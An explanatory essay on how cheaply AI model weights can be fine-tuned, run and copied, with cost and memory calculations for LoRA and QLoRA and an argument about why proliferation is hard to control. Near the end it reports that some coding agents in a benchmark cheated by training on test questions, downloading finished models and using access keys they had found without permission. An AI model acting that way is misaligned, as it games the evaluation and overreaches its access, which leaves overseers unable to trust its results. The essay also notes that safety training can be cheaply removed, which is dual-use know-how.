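# How cheaply AI models can be adapted and copied, and why their spread is hard to control

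## What an AI model is made of and how it gets into other hands

A modern AI model is a set of files that hold a very long list of numbers. Training, which produces those numbers, costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading models. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can then run the model, retrain it for a new purpose at a small fraction of the original cost, or pass on a perfect copy. Many people who study AI misuse therefore conclude that a dangerous model is very hard to contain once one copy is outside its developer's control. How far that conclusion holds depends on what the files contain, what else a person needs to use them, and how they get out.

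### The parts of an AI system

Nearly all current AI models are *neural networks*, programs that pass data through layers of simple processing units. Every connection between two units has a strength, and those strengths are the model's *weights*. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little whenever the network gets an example wrong, and a large model goes through billions or trillions of examples, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*. Nobody writes the weights by hand. (*Parameters* is a slightly wider word that takes in some other learned numbers too. In practice people use the two interchangeably.)

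To run a model, a computer needs its weights and a program that loads them and carries out the arithmetic. The program has to match the model's *architecture*, meaning the number, size and arrangement of its layers, but it can be very short. Nicholas Carlini's *chat gpt 2 in c* (2023) is a complete program for running GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It takes up about 3,000 bytes, or roughly a page of text.

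Developers use training code and training data to make the weights, but a person who only wants to run the finished model needs neither.

Turning a model into a product also takes software. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. Such systems often include filters that block harmful requests or answers. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) add the computing infrastructure, the documentation and the licence to the list of parts. A *safeguard* is anything meant to stop harmful use. Developers train some safeguards into the weights and place others, such as filters, around the model. Someone who copies only the weights does not get the safeguards around the model.

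People use the phrase "model code" loosely for all of this, which causes confusion because the parts differ greatly in what they give to whoever obtains them. Leaked product software, such as that of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, does not include the model behind it. Leaked know-how is more serious. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Such methods are found in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, so a company cannot secure them all in one place. A rival who learns them can train a model more cheaply, but still has to train it.

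*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), argues that a model's weights contain the result of all the computing power, data and technique that went into developing it. Someone with the data and training code for GPT-4 would still have had to spend a reported $78 million on training, and for Google's Gemini Ultra the figure was close to $200 million. Someone with the weights would need only the model's architecture and hardware to run it on. The architecture is compact enough for an engineer to memorise, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

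### Training, retraining and running

*Pretraining* is the long first stage, in which a model learns general patterns from very large amounts of data. Bengio and colleagues say it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is still largely unrefined.

*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further, on a much smaller dataset, to change what it does. Developers use it to make a base model into a helpful assistant and to train it to refuse dangerous requests. A hospital might use it to adapt a general model to radiology. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again, including for purposes the original developer did not intend. Low-rank adaptation, a popular version that needs less computing power, keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small set of added numbers.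 A model made by adapting another is called a *variant*.

Running the finished model, which engineers call *inference*, costs even less per use. RAND cited an estimate of under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A thousand tokens is around 750 words.

Whether a given person can run a given model depends first of all on its size, and for that there is a simple rule:

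file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes 2 bytes. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters, so it takes up about 140 gigabytes and would fit on a large memory stick (Willison 2023, citing a talk by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy). The same calculation gives a rough figure for the working memory a computer needs to load the model. This requirement is harder to meet, because fast memory on AI chips is scarcer and more expensive than disk space.

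*Quantization* reduces the memory a model needs by storing each weight with fewer bits, in effect rounding it, without changing the number of weights. *Optimizing LLMs for Speed and Memory*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing models, reports that a programming model with just over 15 billion parameters needed 29 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 15 at 8 bits and 9.5 at 4 bits. The 4-bit version fits on a graphics card made for video games. On the guide's single test prompt, the 8-bit version gave the same answer as the original and the 4-bit version gave nearly the same answer. One prompt is weak evidence, and the guide warns that results at 4 bits can differ and that quantized models may run somewhat slower.

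### Hosted and open-weight models

Most people use a *hosted model*, whose weights stay on the provider's computers, and access it over the internet. The provider can watch for abuse, limit how much a customer uses, block an account, and fix a flaw for everybody at once. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which gives them their own variant but not its files.

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. The provider's controls no longer apply to a downloaded copy because, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, a model on a user's own hardware is hard or impossible for anyone else to monitor. Such models are often called "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software normally comes with everything needed to rebuild it and few conditions on its use, whereas Meta's Llama models, for example, come without training code and under a restrictive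 licence. The difference hardly matters for control, because the weights alone are enough to run and retrain the model.

Weights leave their developer's hands in three ways: by deliberate release, by theft and by accident.

Developers routinely release model weights on purpose. Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have all published the weights of strong models, and OpenAI did so in August 2025 for the first time since GPT-2. They have good reasons to do this, because outside researchers can then examine the model, small companies can build on it, and a hospital or ministry can use it while keeping its data on its own machines.

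Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. The absence of public cases is weak reassurance, because a victim may not notice that its weights were copied, and a government that had copied them would not announce it.

Model weights can get out by accident, through mistakes or misplaced trust. In the best-known example, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with researchers on condition that they keep them private, but the weights appeared on several websites within about a week of the model's announcement in 2023. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, leading models of their time as irreversibly leaked, citing press reports about LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral.

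A model's *abilities* can spread even if its weights don't, because others can build a model that does the same things. Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a tool for biologists, in November 2020, and a freely available equivalent, OpenFold, followed two years later. *Distillation*, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can speed up such copying. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests. So even perfect security around one company's weights would mainly delay the spread of its model's abilities.

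### The argument

Put together, these facts suggest an argument with three premises:

1. Adapting a capable model costs little.
2. Adaptation can turn the model to harmful ends despite its safeguards.
3. Copies cost almost nothing, and nobody can recall them.

Therefore control over a dangerous model depends on what happens before the first copy gets out.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early and influential account of why the spread of AI models is hard to control, which it called the "proliferation problem". Contributors to the white paper included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The most advanced models then cost tens of millions of dollars to create, but running one was vastly cheaper, so many more people had the means to misuse such a model than to make one. Open release, theft and imitation by competitors could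 each bring a dangerous ability within reach of criminals or hostile governments, whom no regulator can supervise. The paper still called the open release of AI models potentially an important public good, and recommended more caution only for the most capable ones, until developers could show that releasing them was safe.

That version of the argument depends on the low cost of using a model. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023), Chan, Bucknall and colleagues focused instead on the cost of changing one. Public weights let people fine-tune a model without paying for pretraining, and research was reducing the computation fine-tuning takes and making it easier for several parties to share the cost. They expected this to make malicious use easier and oversight harder, but said the size of both harms was very uncertain. *On Regulating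 Downstream AI Developers* (2025) later put the cost of fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the cost of the original training. It also cited evidence that people can remove a model's safety training at relatively low cost while keeping most of its abilities, and that fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens that training unintentionally.

If copying is free, adapted models can spread widely even when adapting a large model is expensive and only a few groups in the world can do it. One group can do the work and everyone else can download the result. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about models whose safeguards someone has removed. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models and so has a commercial reason to play the danger down.

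The same framework also contains the most direct objection to the first premise. The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to fine-tune and run, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from them to lie mainly with well-resourced actors. Someone who gets a free copy of an adapted model avoids the cost of adapting it but still has to pay to run it. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, needed at least $200,000 worth of chips even at 8 bits per parameter, though renting costs less at first. The need for hardware therefore still limits who can use a model after it leaks. Kembery (2024) argued in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that this limit is weakening. Governments have relied on powerful models needing large, visible computing centres, and smaller, more efficient models reduce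 that need, though he noted that nobody knows how fast.

The argument makes two further assumptions without stating them. The first is that the model is dangerous, meaning that it lets people do harm they could not have done with what was already available. Researchers call this added danger the *marginal risk* of a release. For many models it may be close to nothing, in which case it hardly matters how easily they spread. The second assumption is that the developer can recognize the danger in time, which Anderljung and colleagues doubted. Users can discover new abilities months after a model is in use, by finding better ways to prompt it or giving it new tools, so a developer may learn that a model needed containing only after it has published the weights or lost them. Theft can happen even earlier, before the model has gone on sale. If control depends on the period before the first copy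 gets out, developers have to exercise it when they and everyone else know least about what the model can do.

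## Why adapting a trained model costs far less than training one

Adapting a capable model costs little. Pretraining and fine-tuning use the same procedure, but fine-tuning starts from a model that already works, so it needs far less data.

### What happens during fine-tuning

Suppose a company wants a model to answer customers' questions in a particular manner, and its staff have written a few thousand questions with good answers. The training program feeds the model a question and the beginning of the answer. The model outputs a probability for every token that could come next, and the program looks up the probability of the token that actually does. From this it computes the error, which engineers call the *loss*:

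loss = −log(probability of the correct token)

A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 20% gives 1.6. The program averages the loss over all the answer tokens in a small batch of examples.

Next, the program works backwards through the network. For every weight, it calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. These values make up the *gradient*. The program then changes each weight very slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next batch. After a few hundred or a few thousand of these steps, the model's answers look like the company's examples.

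Pretraining runs the same loop from random weights, so the model has to learn spelling, grammar, facts and arithmetic from the data, which takes trillions of tokens. The company's examples don't have to teach any of that. They only make one kind of answer more likely than the others the model could already produce, and a few thousand examples can be enough. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning on little data should work badly when the model lacks the underlying ability.

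### The computation

There is a standard rule of thumb for the amount of computation in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from counting what happens to a single weight when the model trains on a single token. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from an AI company that promotes fine-tuning, goes through the count. On the way forward, the computer multiplies the weight by an input and adds the result to a running total. On the way back it does this twice more, once to pass the error to the layer below and once to work out how the weight itself should change. That makes three multiplications and three additions. (The count leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, so it is too low for very long documents.)

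Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of pretraining data. Pretraining needs

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens, or about 7.5 million words, needs

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The second number is 1.5 million times smaller. The model is the same size in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the amount of data.

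The cost of a training run depends on the number of operations, the speed of the chip and the price of renting it. NVIDIA's H100, a GPU (the type of chip used for most AI training), can do nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Real training runs reach perhaps 40% of that speed. At this rate, the fine-tuning run takes just under 3 GPU-hours, and pretraining takes about 4.4 million, or 500 years on a single chip. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the price of seven H100-hours at "a few tens of dollars", which suggests roughly $3 to $6 an hour. Fine-tuning would then cost about $10 to $20, and pretraining $13 million to $26 million.

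The $10 to $20 is a minimum. Developers usually go through a small dataset several times, which multiplies the cost, and they often need a few failed attempts before one works. They also have to pay people, and Solaiman and colleagues point out that labour and time are often expensive parts of adaptation. But even if the estimate were a thousand times too low, fine-tuning would still cost less than 0.1% of what pretraining did. For a small run like this one, the share is far below the 1% limit given in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*.

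### LoRA

Fine-tuning a large model takes a great deal of memory as well as computation, so cheap computation alone did not make it easy for everyone. In *LoRA* (2021), Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft proposed low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which removes most of the extra memory that training takes.

Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. A layer takes in a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by its matrix *W*, and passes on the result *h*. Full fine-tuning changes every number in *W*. LoRA leaves *W* alone and adds a second path beside it:

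h = Wx + BAx

Only *A* and *B* change during training. *A* is a short, wide matrix that reduces the input to a few numbers, and *B* is a tall, narrow one that expands them back to full length. The *rank* is how many numbers *A* produces.

If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. At rank 16, *A* is 16 × 8,192 and *B* is 8,192 × 16, so together they contain 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many as *W*. *B* starts as all zeros, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. After training, the developer can multiply *B* by *A* and add the product to *W*, so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

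*A* and *B* can't represent every possible change to *W*. At rank 16, each row of the change has to be a mixture of the same 16 rows. Hu and colleagues guessed that this would rarely matter, because the changes that fine-tuning makes are simple compared with the model itself. Their results supported the guess. With GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, a rank of one or two was enough on the tasks they tried. LoRA cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file that stored the result, called an *adapter*, only had to hold *A* and *B*, so it took up 35 megabytes instead of 350 gigabytes. A hundred customized versions of GPT-3 would take up 35 terabytes as full copies, but 354 gigabytes as one copy of the model plus a hundred adapters.

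LoRA saves much less computation than memory. The computer still has to run every token forward through the whole model and pass the error back through it. It skips only the third step, working out how each original weight should change. Thinking Machines Lab calculates that LoRA therefore takes slightly more than two thirds as much computation as full fine-tuning.

### Fitting the job into memory

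Full fine-tuning takes so much memory because the computer has to hold several numbers for each weight. In one common setup, the weight takes 2 bytes and its gradient takes another 2. Adam, the usual training algorithm, also keeps two running averages of past gradients for each weight, at 4 bytes apiece. The total is 12 bytes per weight, six times what it takes just to load the model. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) gives a matching figure of over 780 gigabytes for a model with 65 billion parameters. Other setups use more or less memory. Solaiman and colleagues give 3.25 terabytes for Llama 3.1 405B, or about 8 bytes per weight.

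LoRA keeps gradients and running averages only for the adapter. The original weights still take 2 bytes each, and for a large model they now take up nearly all of the memory. QLoRA, the method of Dettmers and colleagues, shrinks them by quantization. It stores each frozen weight in 4 bits, or half a byte, and briefly expands the weights to 16 bits, one group at a time, when they are used in a calculation. The adapter stays at 16 bits.

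Until then, quantization had worked for running models but failed in training, because training changes the weights by amounts too small for a 4-bit number to represent. QLoRA avoids this by never changing the 4-bit numbers. It also spaces the 16 available values closer together near zero, where the weights cluster, which loses less precision than spacing them evenly.

The table below shows the calculations for the 70-billion-parameter model with an adapter 0.4% of its size. The last column assumes chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, such as the H100.

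| Method | Original weights | Everything else | Total | Chips needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 140 GB | 700 GB | 840 GB | 11 |
| LoRA | 140 GB | about 3 GB | 143 GB | 2 |
| QLoRA | 35 GB | about 3 GB | 38 GB | 1 |

The table leaves out the memory needed for intermediate results while processing each batch, which grows with the length of the texts. Measurements suggest that this need not add much. *FinLoRA* (2024), which adapted models to financial tasks, reports about 43 gigabytes of memory for a 4-bit Llama 3 70B. *The nextAI Solution to the NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama 2 70B in 16 hours on one NVIDIA A100, the chip that preceded the H100, using just under 40 gigabytes. Even at H100 prices, 16 hours on one chip costs less than $100.

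### Alpaca and Guanaco

Two projects in the first half of 2023 made the low cost of adaptation widely known. In March, a few weeks after Meta announced LLaMA, a Stanford University group published *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), a model it had made from the smallest LLaMA for less than $600. LLaMA could continue a text but was poor at following instructions. The group started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written, and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 more in the same style for under $500. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on these took 3 hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100. The group retrained all the weights, without using LoRA.

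Five of Alpaca's authors then did a blind comparison of its answers with those of text-davinci-003. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. That is a striking score for $600, but it measures how well the answers read on a fairly small set of everyday requests. Alpaca often made things up, more so than text-davinci-003. For instance, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. It had learned to answer in the style of text-davinci-003 without acquiring all of that model's knowledge. The $600 also excludes what Meta spent pretraining LLaMA and what OpenAI spent on text-davinci-003, which wrote the training examples.

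In May, Dettmers and colleagues followed with QLoRA, which they used to train a family of chatbots named Guanaco. The largest, with 65 billion parameters, took 24 hours to train on one professional GPU. On a popular set of test questions, with GPT-4 as the judge, it reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score. The 33-billion-parameter version reached 97.8% after less than 12 hours of training on a consumer graphics card. Dettmers and colleagues warned that such chatbot benchmarks were not trustworthy. In their own tournament, GPT-4 finished far ahead of both Guanaco and ChatGPT, so Guanaco had caught up only with the weaker of the two OpenAI models.

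The same project produced early evidence that the quality of the examples matters more than their number. Training on 9,000 conversations produced a better chatbot than training on 450,000 examples from a larger collection.

### How few examples are enough

Alpaca and Guanaco learned a conversational style. By 2025, researchers were asking whether a small dataset could also teach a model to reason, meaning to write out many intermediate steps, check them, and go back when something looks wrong. OpenAI and DeepSeek had produced this behaviour with large amounts of further training.

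In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,000 difficult questions with worked reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours. The original model solved 8 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and the fine-tuned model solved 15. Fine-tuning also raised the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 49% to about 57%.

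An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the answers in the training set correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones on purpose because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning more than the solutions. They suspect that the model had already gained the ability to reason in pretraining and that their examples merely activated it.

When the model was in use, the group also had a program add the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, which made it continue. This raised the score to 17 problems and seemed to show that accuracy grows steadily with thinking time. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) later found the same pattern in models without the fine-tuning, and traced it mostly to the other half of the method, which cuts the reasoning short. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples therefore explains the higher scores,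 but not the link between thinking time and accuracy.

The best evidence that a fine-tuned model's ability comes mostly from pretraining is in *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned two models from the same family on only 817 examples. Both models had 32 billion parameters and the same architecture, but the newer one had been pretrained on much better mathematical and programming data. After identical fine-tuning, the newer model scored 57.1% on the AIME mathematics exam and the older one scored 10.0%, so a small dataset is enough only for a model that has already learned the subject.

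It is uncertain how far the result extends beyond mathematics. The Qwen2.5 models were pretrained on an unusual amount of mathematics, so Thinking Machines Lab avoided them in some of its experiments. A subject that pretraining covered thinly may need far more examples. *m1* (2025) applied the s1 recipe to medicine, again with 1,000 examples, and training a 7-billion-parameter model took minutes on eight H100s. But there is also a great deal of public text about medicine.

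The figure of 1,000 examples also leaves out the work of choosing them. Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,000 questions, had Gemini write out reasoning for all of them, and used other models to filter out the easy ones. When they picked 1,000 at random instead, the fine-tuned model solved 11 of the 30 AIME problems. Training on all 59,000 took 394 GPU-hours and raised that to 16, about the same as the chosen 1,000 gave in 7 GPU-hours. A difference of one or two problems isn't meaningful on a test this short. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems. They also showed that carelessly chosen data can make a model worse. Training on 100,000 examples from a popular collection lowered their model's AIME score from 16.5% to 6.5%. But both groups published their datasets, so others can reuse them without repeating this work.

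Both datasets also depended on stronger models that had already learned to reason. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation cannot by itself push the best models further, since it needs such a teacher. A small budget was enough for a large part of the improvement, but more data still helped. DeepSeek's own distilled model, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6% on AIME, against 56.7% for s1 with its trick.

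*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) examines how little of a model has to change. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Using a variant of LoRA, they trained just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, which raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions instead raised it only to 83%. The paper also cites an earlier score of 88.2% for the untrained model, so part of the gain may reflect how the test was run. On six harder tests, training 196 numbers gave 87% of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion.

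Training such a tiny update can still take a lot of compute, because the whole model has to run for every attempt. But the update's size supports the idea that the model already had the ability, since 26 bytes can hold very little mathematical knowledge. Morris and colleagues add that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

### Where the cheap methods fall short

Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or outperformed full fine-tuning. Later studies were less favourable. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, LoRA averaged about two points lower than full fine-tuning across more than 100 tasks. In another, which used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 did worse at both following instructions and absorbing large amounts of new text. Raising the rank to 256 closed the gap for instructions but not for new text.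 The review also warns that some earlier studies that found the two methods equal used the same data to choose the best version of a model and to score it.

Thinking Machines Lab's experiments explain much of this disagreement. The company varied the rank from 1 to 512 and searched for the best step size for each setting. It found that LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning, and ended at the same loss, as long as the adapters covered all the layers and were large enough for the data. Hu and colleagues had put adapters only on the part of the network that relates words to one another, and many people copied that choice. LoRA also needed steps about ten times larger than full fine-tuning, so a comparison that used the same step size for both would have made LoRA look worse than it is. Hugging Face has since turned the findings into instructions for its own free training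 software, in *LoRA Without Regret*.

A rough calculation shows when the second condition holds. Thinking Machines Lab cites research suggesting that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that typical text contains about 1 bit of new information per token. The 10 million tokens in the earlier example therefore contain at most 10 million bits. An adapter with 0.4% as many parameters as a 70-billion-parameter model can store more than 500 million bits. The 15 trillion tokens of pretraining would need more than 25,000 times the adapter's capacity. LoRA is therefore not a realistic replacement for pretraining, but most fine-tuning datasets fit easily in an adapter.

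Capacity alone does not determine which method works better. *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on three tasks, using three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and searching for good settings for each method. Full fine-tuning was better by at least 4 points at teaching models altered facts. LoRA was better by 2 to 4 points on medical exam questions, perhaps because its limits kept the model from learning chance patterns in the training data. The two were about equal at writing database queries. Because the models were small and the scores come mostly from single runs, the exact margins may not carry over to larger models.

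LoRA may also fall short on programming. In *LoRA-GA²* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 8.5 points lower on a coding test after ordinary LoRA than after full fine-tuning. Choosing better starting values for *A* and *B* reduced the gap to 1.8 points, which suggests that much of it came from the starting values and not from a fixed limit of small adapters.

Other recent work is mostly consistent with this. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), an overview, reports that LoRA usually performs slightly worse than full fine-tuning, but does better where full fine-tuning fits its data too closely. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) adds that LoRA is more sensitive to its settings but keeps a model closer to what it learned in pretraining. In an image model, *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) found no difference between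 training 0.26% of the weights and training all of them, but its results varied so much from run to run that it could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

When LoRA isn't good enough, full fine-tuning is still far cheaper than pretraining. It takes about one and a half times as much computation as LoRA, though it needs many more chips at once. Small adapters do worst when a model has to learn a large body of new material. At the speed and prices above, full fine-tuning of the 70-billion-parameter model on 10 billion new tokens would take about 2,900 GPU-hours and cost roughly $9,000 to $18,000, about 1/1,500 of what pretraining cost. This assumes that someone has 10 billion tokens on the subject worth training on.

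## The skill and hardware that adaptation still requires

Alpaca, Guanaco and s1 all started from models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, small enough to retrain on one or two servers. The strongest open-weight models are now many times larger, which is why Tse and colleagues object that only well-resourced actors can make much use of them. If they are right, adaptation costs little only for small models, not for the ones that could do the most harm.

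"Expertise" here covers three skills that people often confuse: running a model, adapting it, and knowing which data would make it better at a hard task. Someone can have the first without the second, or the first two without the third. Money now buys most of what running and adapting a model require, but it helps less with choosing the data.

### Running a very large model

At 4 bits per weight, a model with a trillion parameters takes up

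10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes.

Seven H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could just hold it, but the text the model is working on also takes up memory, so in practice it needs a server with eight. Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fits the estimate. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, a guide from the developers of a popular free program for running language models, lists eight H200s as the requirement at 4 bits. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* uses four B200s. Both chips are newer than the H100 and have more memory.

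Training needs more memory. The table below extends the earlier memory calculation to larger models, again assuming an adapter 0.4% of the model's size and 12 bytes for every weight that training changes. It also lists the minimum number of H100s needed in each case.

| Parameters | Running at 4 bits | QLoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 35 GB (1 chip) | 38 GB (1 chip) | 840 GB (11 chips) |
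| 1 trillion | 500 GB (7 chips) | about 550 GB (7 chips) | 12,000 GB (150 chips) |
| 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB (18 chips) | about 1,530 GB (20 chips) | 33,600 GB (420 chips) |

The last row is the size of Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI published in July 2026. K3 is a good test of the objection because it was close to the best models of its time. Moonshot conceded in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The three were level on some tests. All of them scored between 88.0 and 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, according to Moonshot's model card, also titled *Kimi K3*.

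K3 is a *mixture-of-experts* model. Its layers contain 896 separate blocks of weights, called experts, and for each token the model picks 16 of them. It therefore uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters on any one token, and the arithmetic is correspondingly cheap. Fine-tuning K3 on 10 million tokens would take about

6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) ≈ 6.2 × 10¹⁸ operations,

only one and a half times as many as for a 70-billion-parameter model. But different tokens need different experts, so all the weights have to be in memory at once. What makes K3 hard to handle is its size in memory, which forces the user to make many chips work together.

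Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 linked AI chips, which is an efficient way to serve many customers, but the model can run on far fewer. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), it barely fits on one server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips, and needs at least 16 of the older B200s. vLLM's separate guide, *Kimi K3* (2026), also includes a tested setup for two servers of H200s, and rates the job as "hard".

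Such servers are expensive to buy, but anyone with a credit card can rent them. On July 28, the day after the release, the cloud company Hyperstack got K3 running on 32 rented H100s, a chip that the official instructions did not support. The files came to 1,561 gigabytes, a little more than the simple rule predicts, presumably because parts of the model use more than 4 bits. The model was ready eleven minutes after the software started. Hyperstack sells this hardware and reported a single run, but its price of $64 an hour, or $2 per chip, is not unusual. A 40-hour week would cost about $2,600, and a month of continuous use about $46,000.

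The vLLM team had also done the hardest programming before the weights came out. It wrote new code for K3's unusual design and published it for free on release day. Users who could never have written that code need only follow the instructions. Running a model therefore now requires tens of dollars an hour and some competence with servers, which excludes most individuals but not a small company or a criminal group with some money.

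### Adapting it

In theory, the 32 H100s that run K3 also have enough memory to fine-tune it with QLoRA. Full fine-tuning would need at least 420 H100s, which would cost $840 an hour at $2 an hour each. Training one model across hundreds of chips also takes specialised engineering, and mistakes waste expensive computing time.

Hosted fine-tuning services sell this engineering. The customer supplies the data and decides how the training should go, while the provider runs it on its own chips. Thinking Machines Lab opened such a service to everyone on December 12, 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Customers could use it to fine-tune Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, according to the company's announcement, *Tinker*. Prices are low for small models. In *Tinker Model Pricing*, Huynh (2026), who writes for a competing company, gives $0.44 per million training tokens for an 8-billion-parameter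 model, so 10 million tokens would cost $4.40. He estimates that this is two to four times the price of the hardware alone, but the customer does not have to set anything up.

Fireworks AI, another provider, offers LoRA training on K3 itself, but for now only to customers who apply for access. The company's *Make Kimi K3 Yours* describes training K3 to combine a few given numbers into a target number. K3 usually got about 80% of the way at first, and after about ten training steps it solved nearly every puzzle. The company says a small run of 20 steps costs about $65, but not which model that price is for. These results, on toy problems and from a company advertising its product, show that the training system works at 2.8 trillion parameters, but not how well it would handle a difficult task. Fireworks AI's *Own Your AI* also announced full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, for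 models up to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5.

But the provider can turn a customer away, and the training data passes through its computers, so these services are a better answer to the objection for honest users than for criminals. The provider's control still ends with the training. Fireworks AI tells customers in *Fireworks Training* that they can download their adapters, merge them with the public weights and run the result elsewhere.

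AI agents can do some of the engineering too. A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs programs on its own until it has finished a task. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave such agents a small base model, one H100 and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular test. Across seven tests and four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, the best agent as of March 2026 averaged 23.2%, while the developers' own fine-tuned versions of the models averaged 51.1%.

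Agents improved quickly after that. When Moonshot ran the same benchmark for K3's launch in July, on a different NVIDIA chip, Claude Fable 5 scored 41.4% and K3 scored 36.6%. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026), from a group at Chinese universities and Alibaba, reported 39.0% with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI. The untrained base models averaged 7.5%, so the system closed about 72% of the gap to the developers' versions. The system beat those versions at calling software tools correctly, by 92% to 85%, but was far behind in competition mathematics, with 11% against 29%.

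The same GLM-5.2, which no provider can switch off, scored only 31.7% in an ordinary coding agent. TrainExplorer splits the work between several agents and changes how they search. One agent first picks promising methods from a library of more than 300 research papers, so that the system does not just keep adjusting its first idea. The others then change one part of the training at a time and compare the results to see what helped. This is roughly how a competent engineer would work. In a test on the smallest base model, leaving out the library lowered the score from 37.8% to 32.5%, and leaving out the one-change rule lowered it to 34.2%.

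These scores may overstate what the agents can do. The base models were about a thousandth the size of K3 and fit on a single chip, so the agents never had to coordinate several servers. Some agents also cheated in the original benchmark by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of making one, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. A person who cannot tell a real improvement from a faked one would get little from such an agent.

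### Knowing what to teach it

*PostTrainBench* gives every agent a test that scores its attempts, so the agent can always check whether it is improving. Somebody who wants a model to be better at diagnosing faults in jet engines has no such test. They have to know which examples are correct, which are typical of the real work, and what the model is getting wrong, and skill at training models isn't enough to know this.

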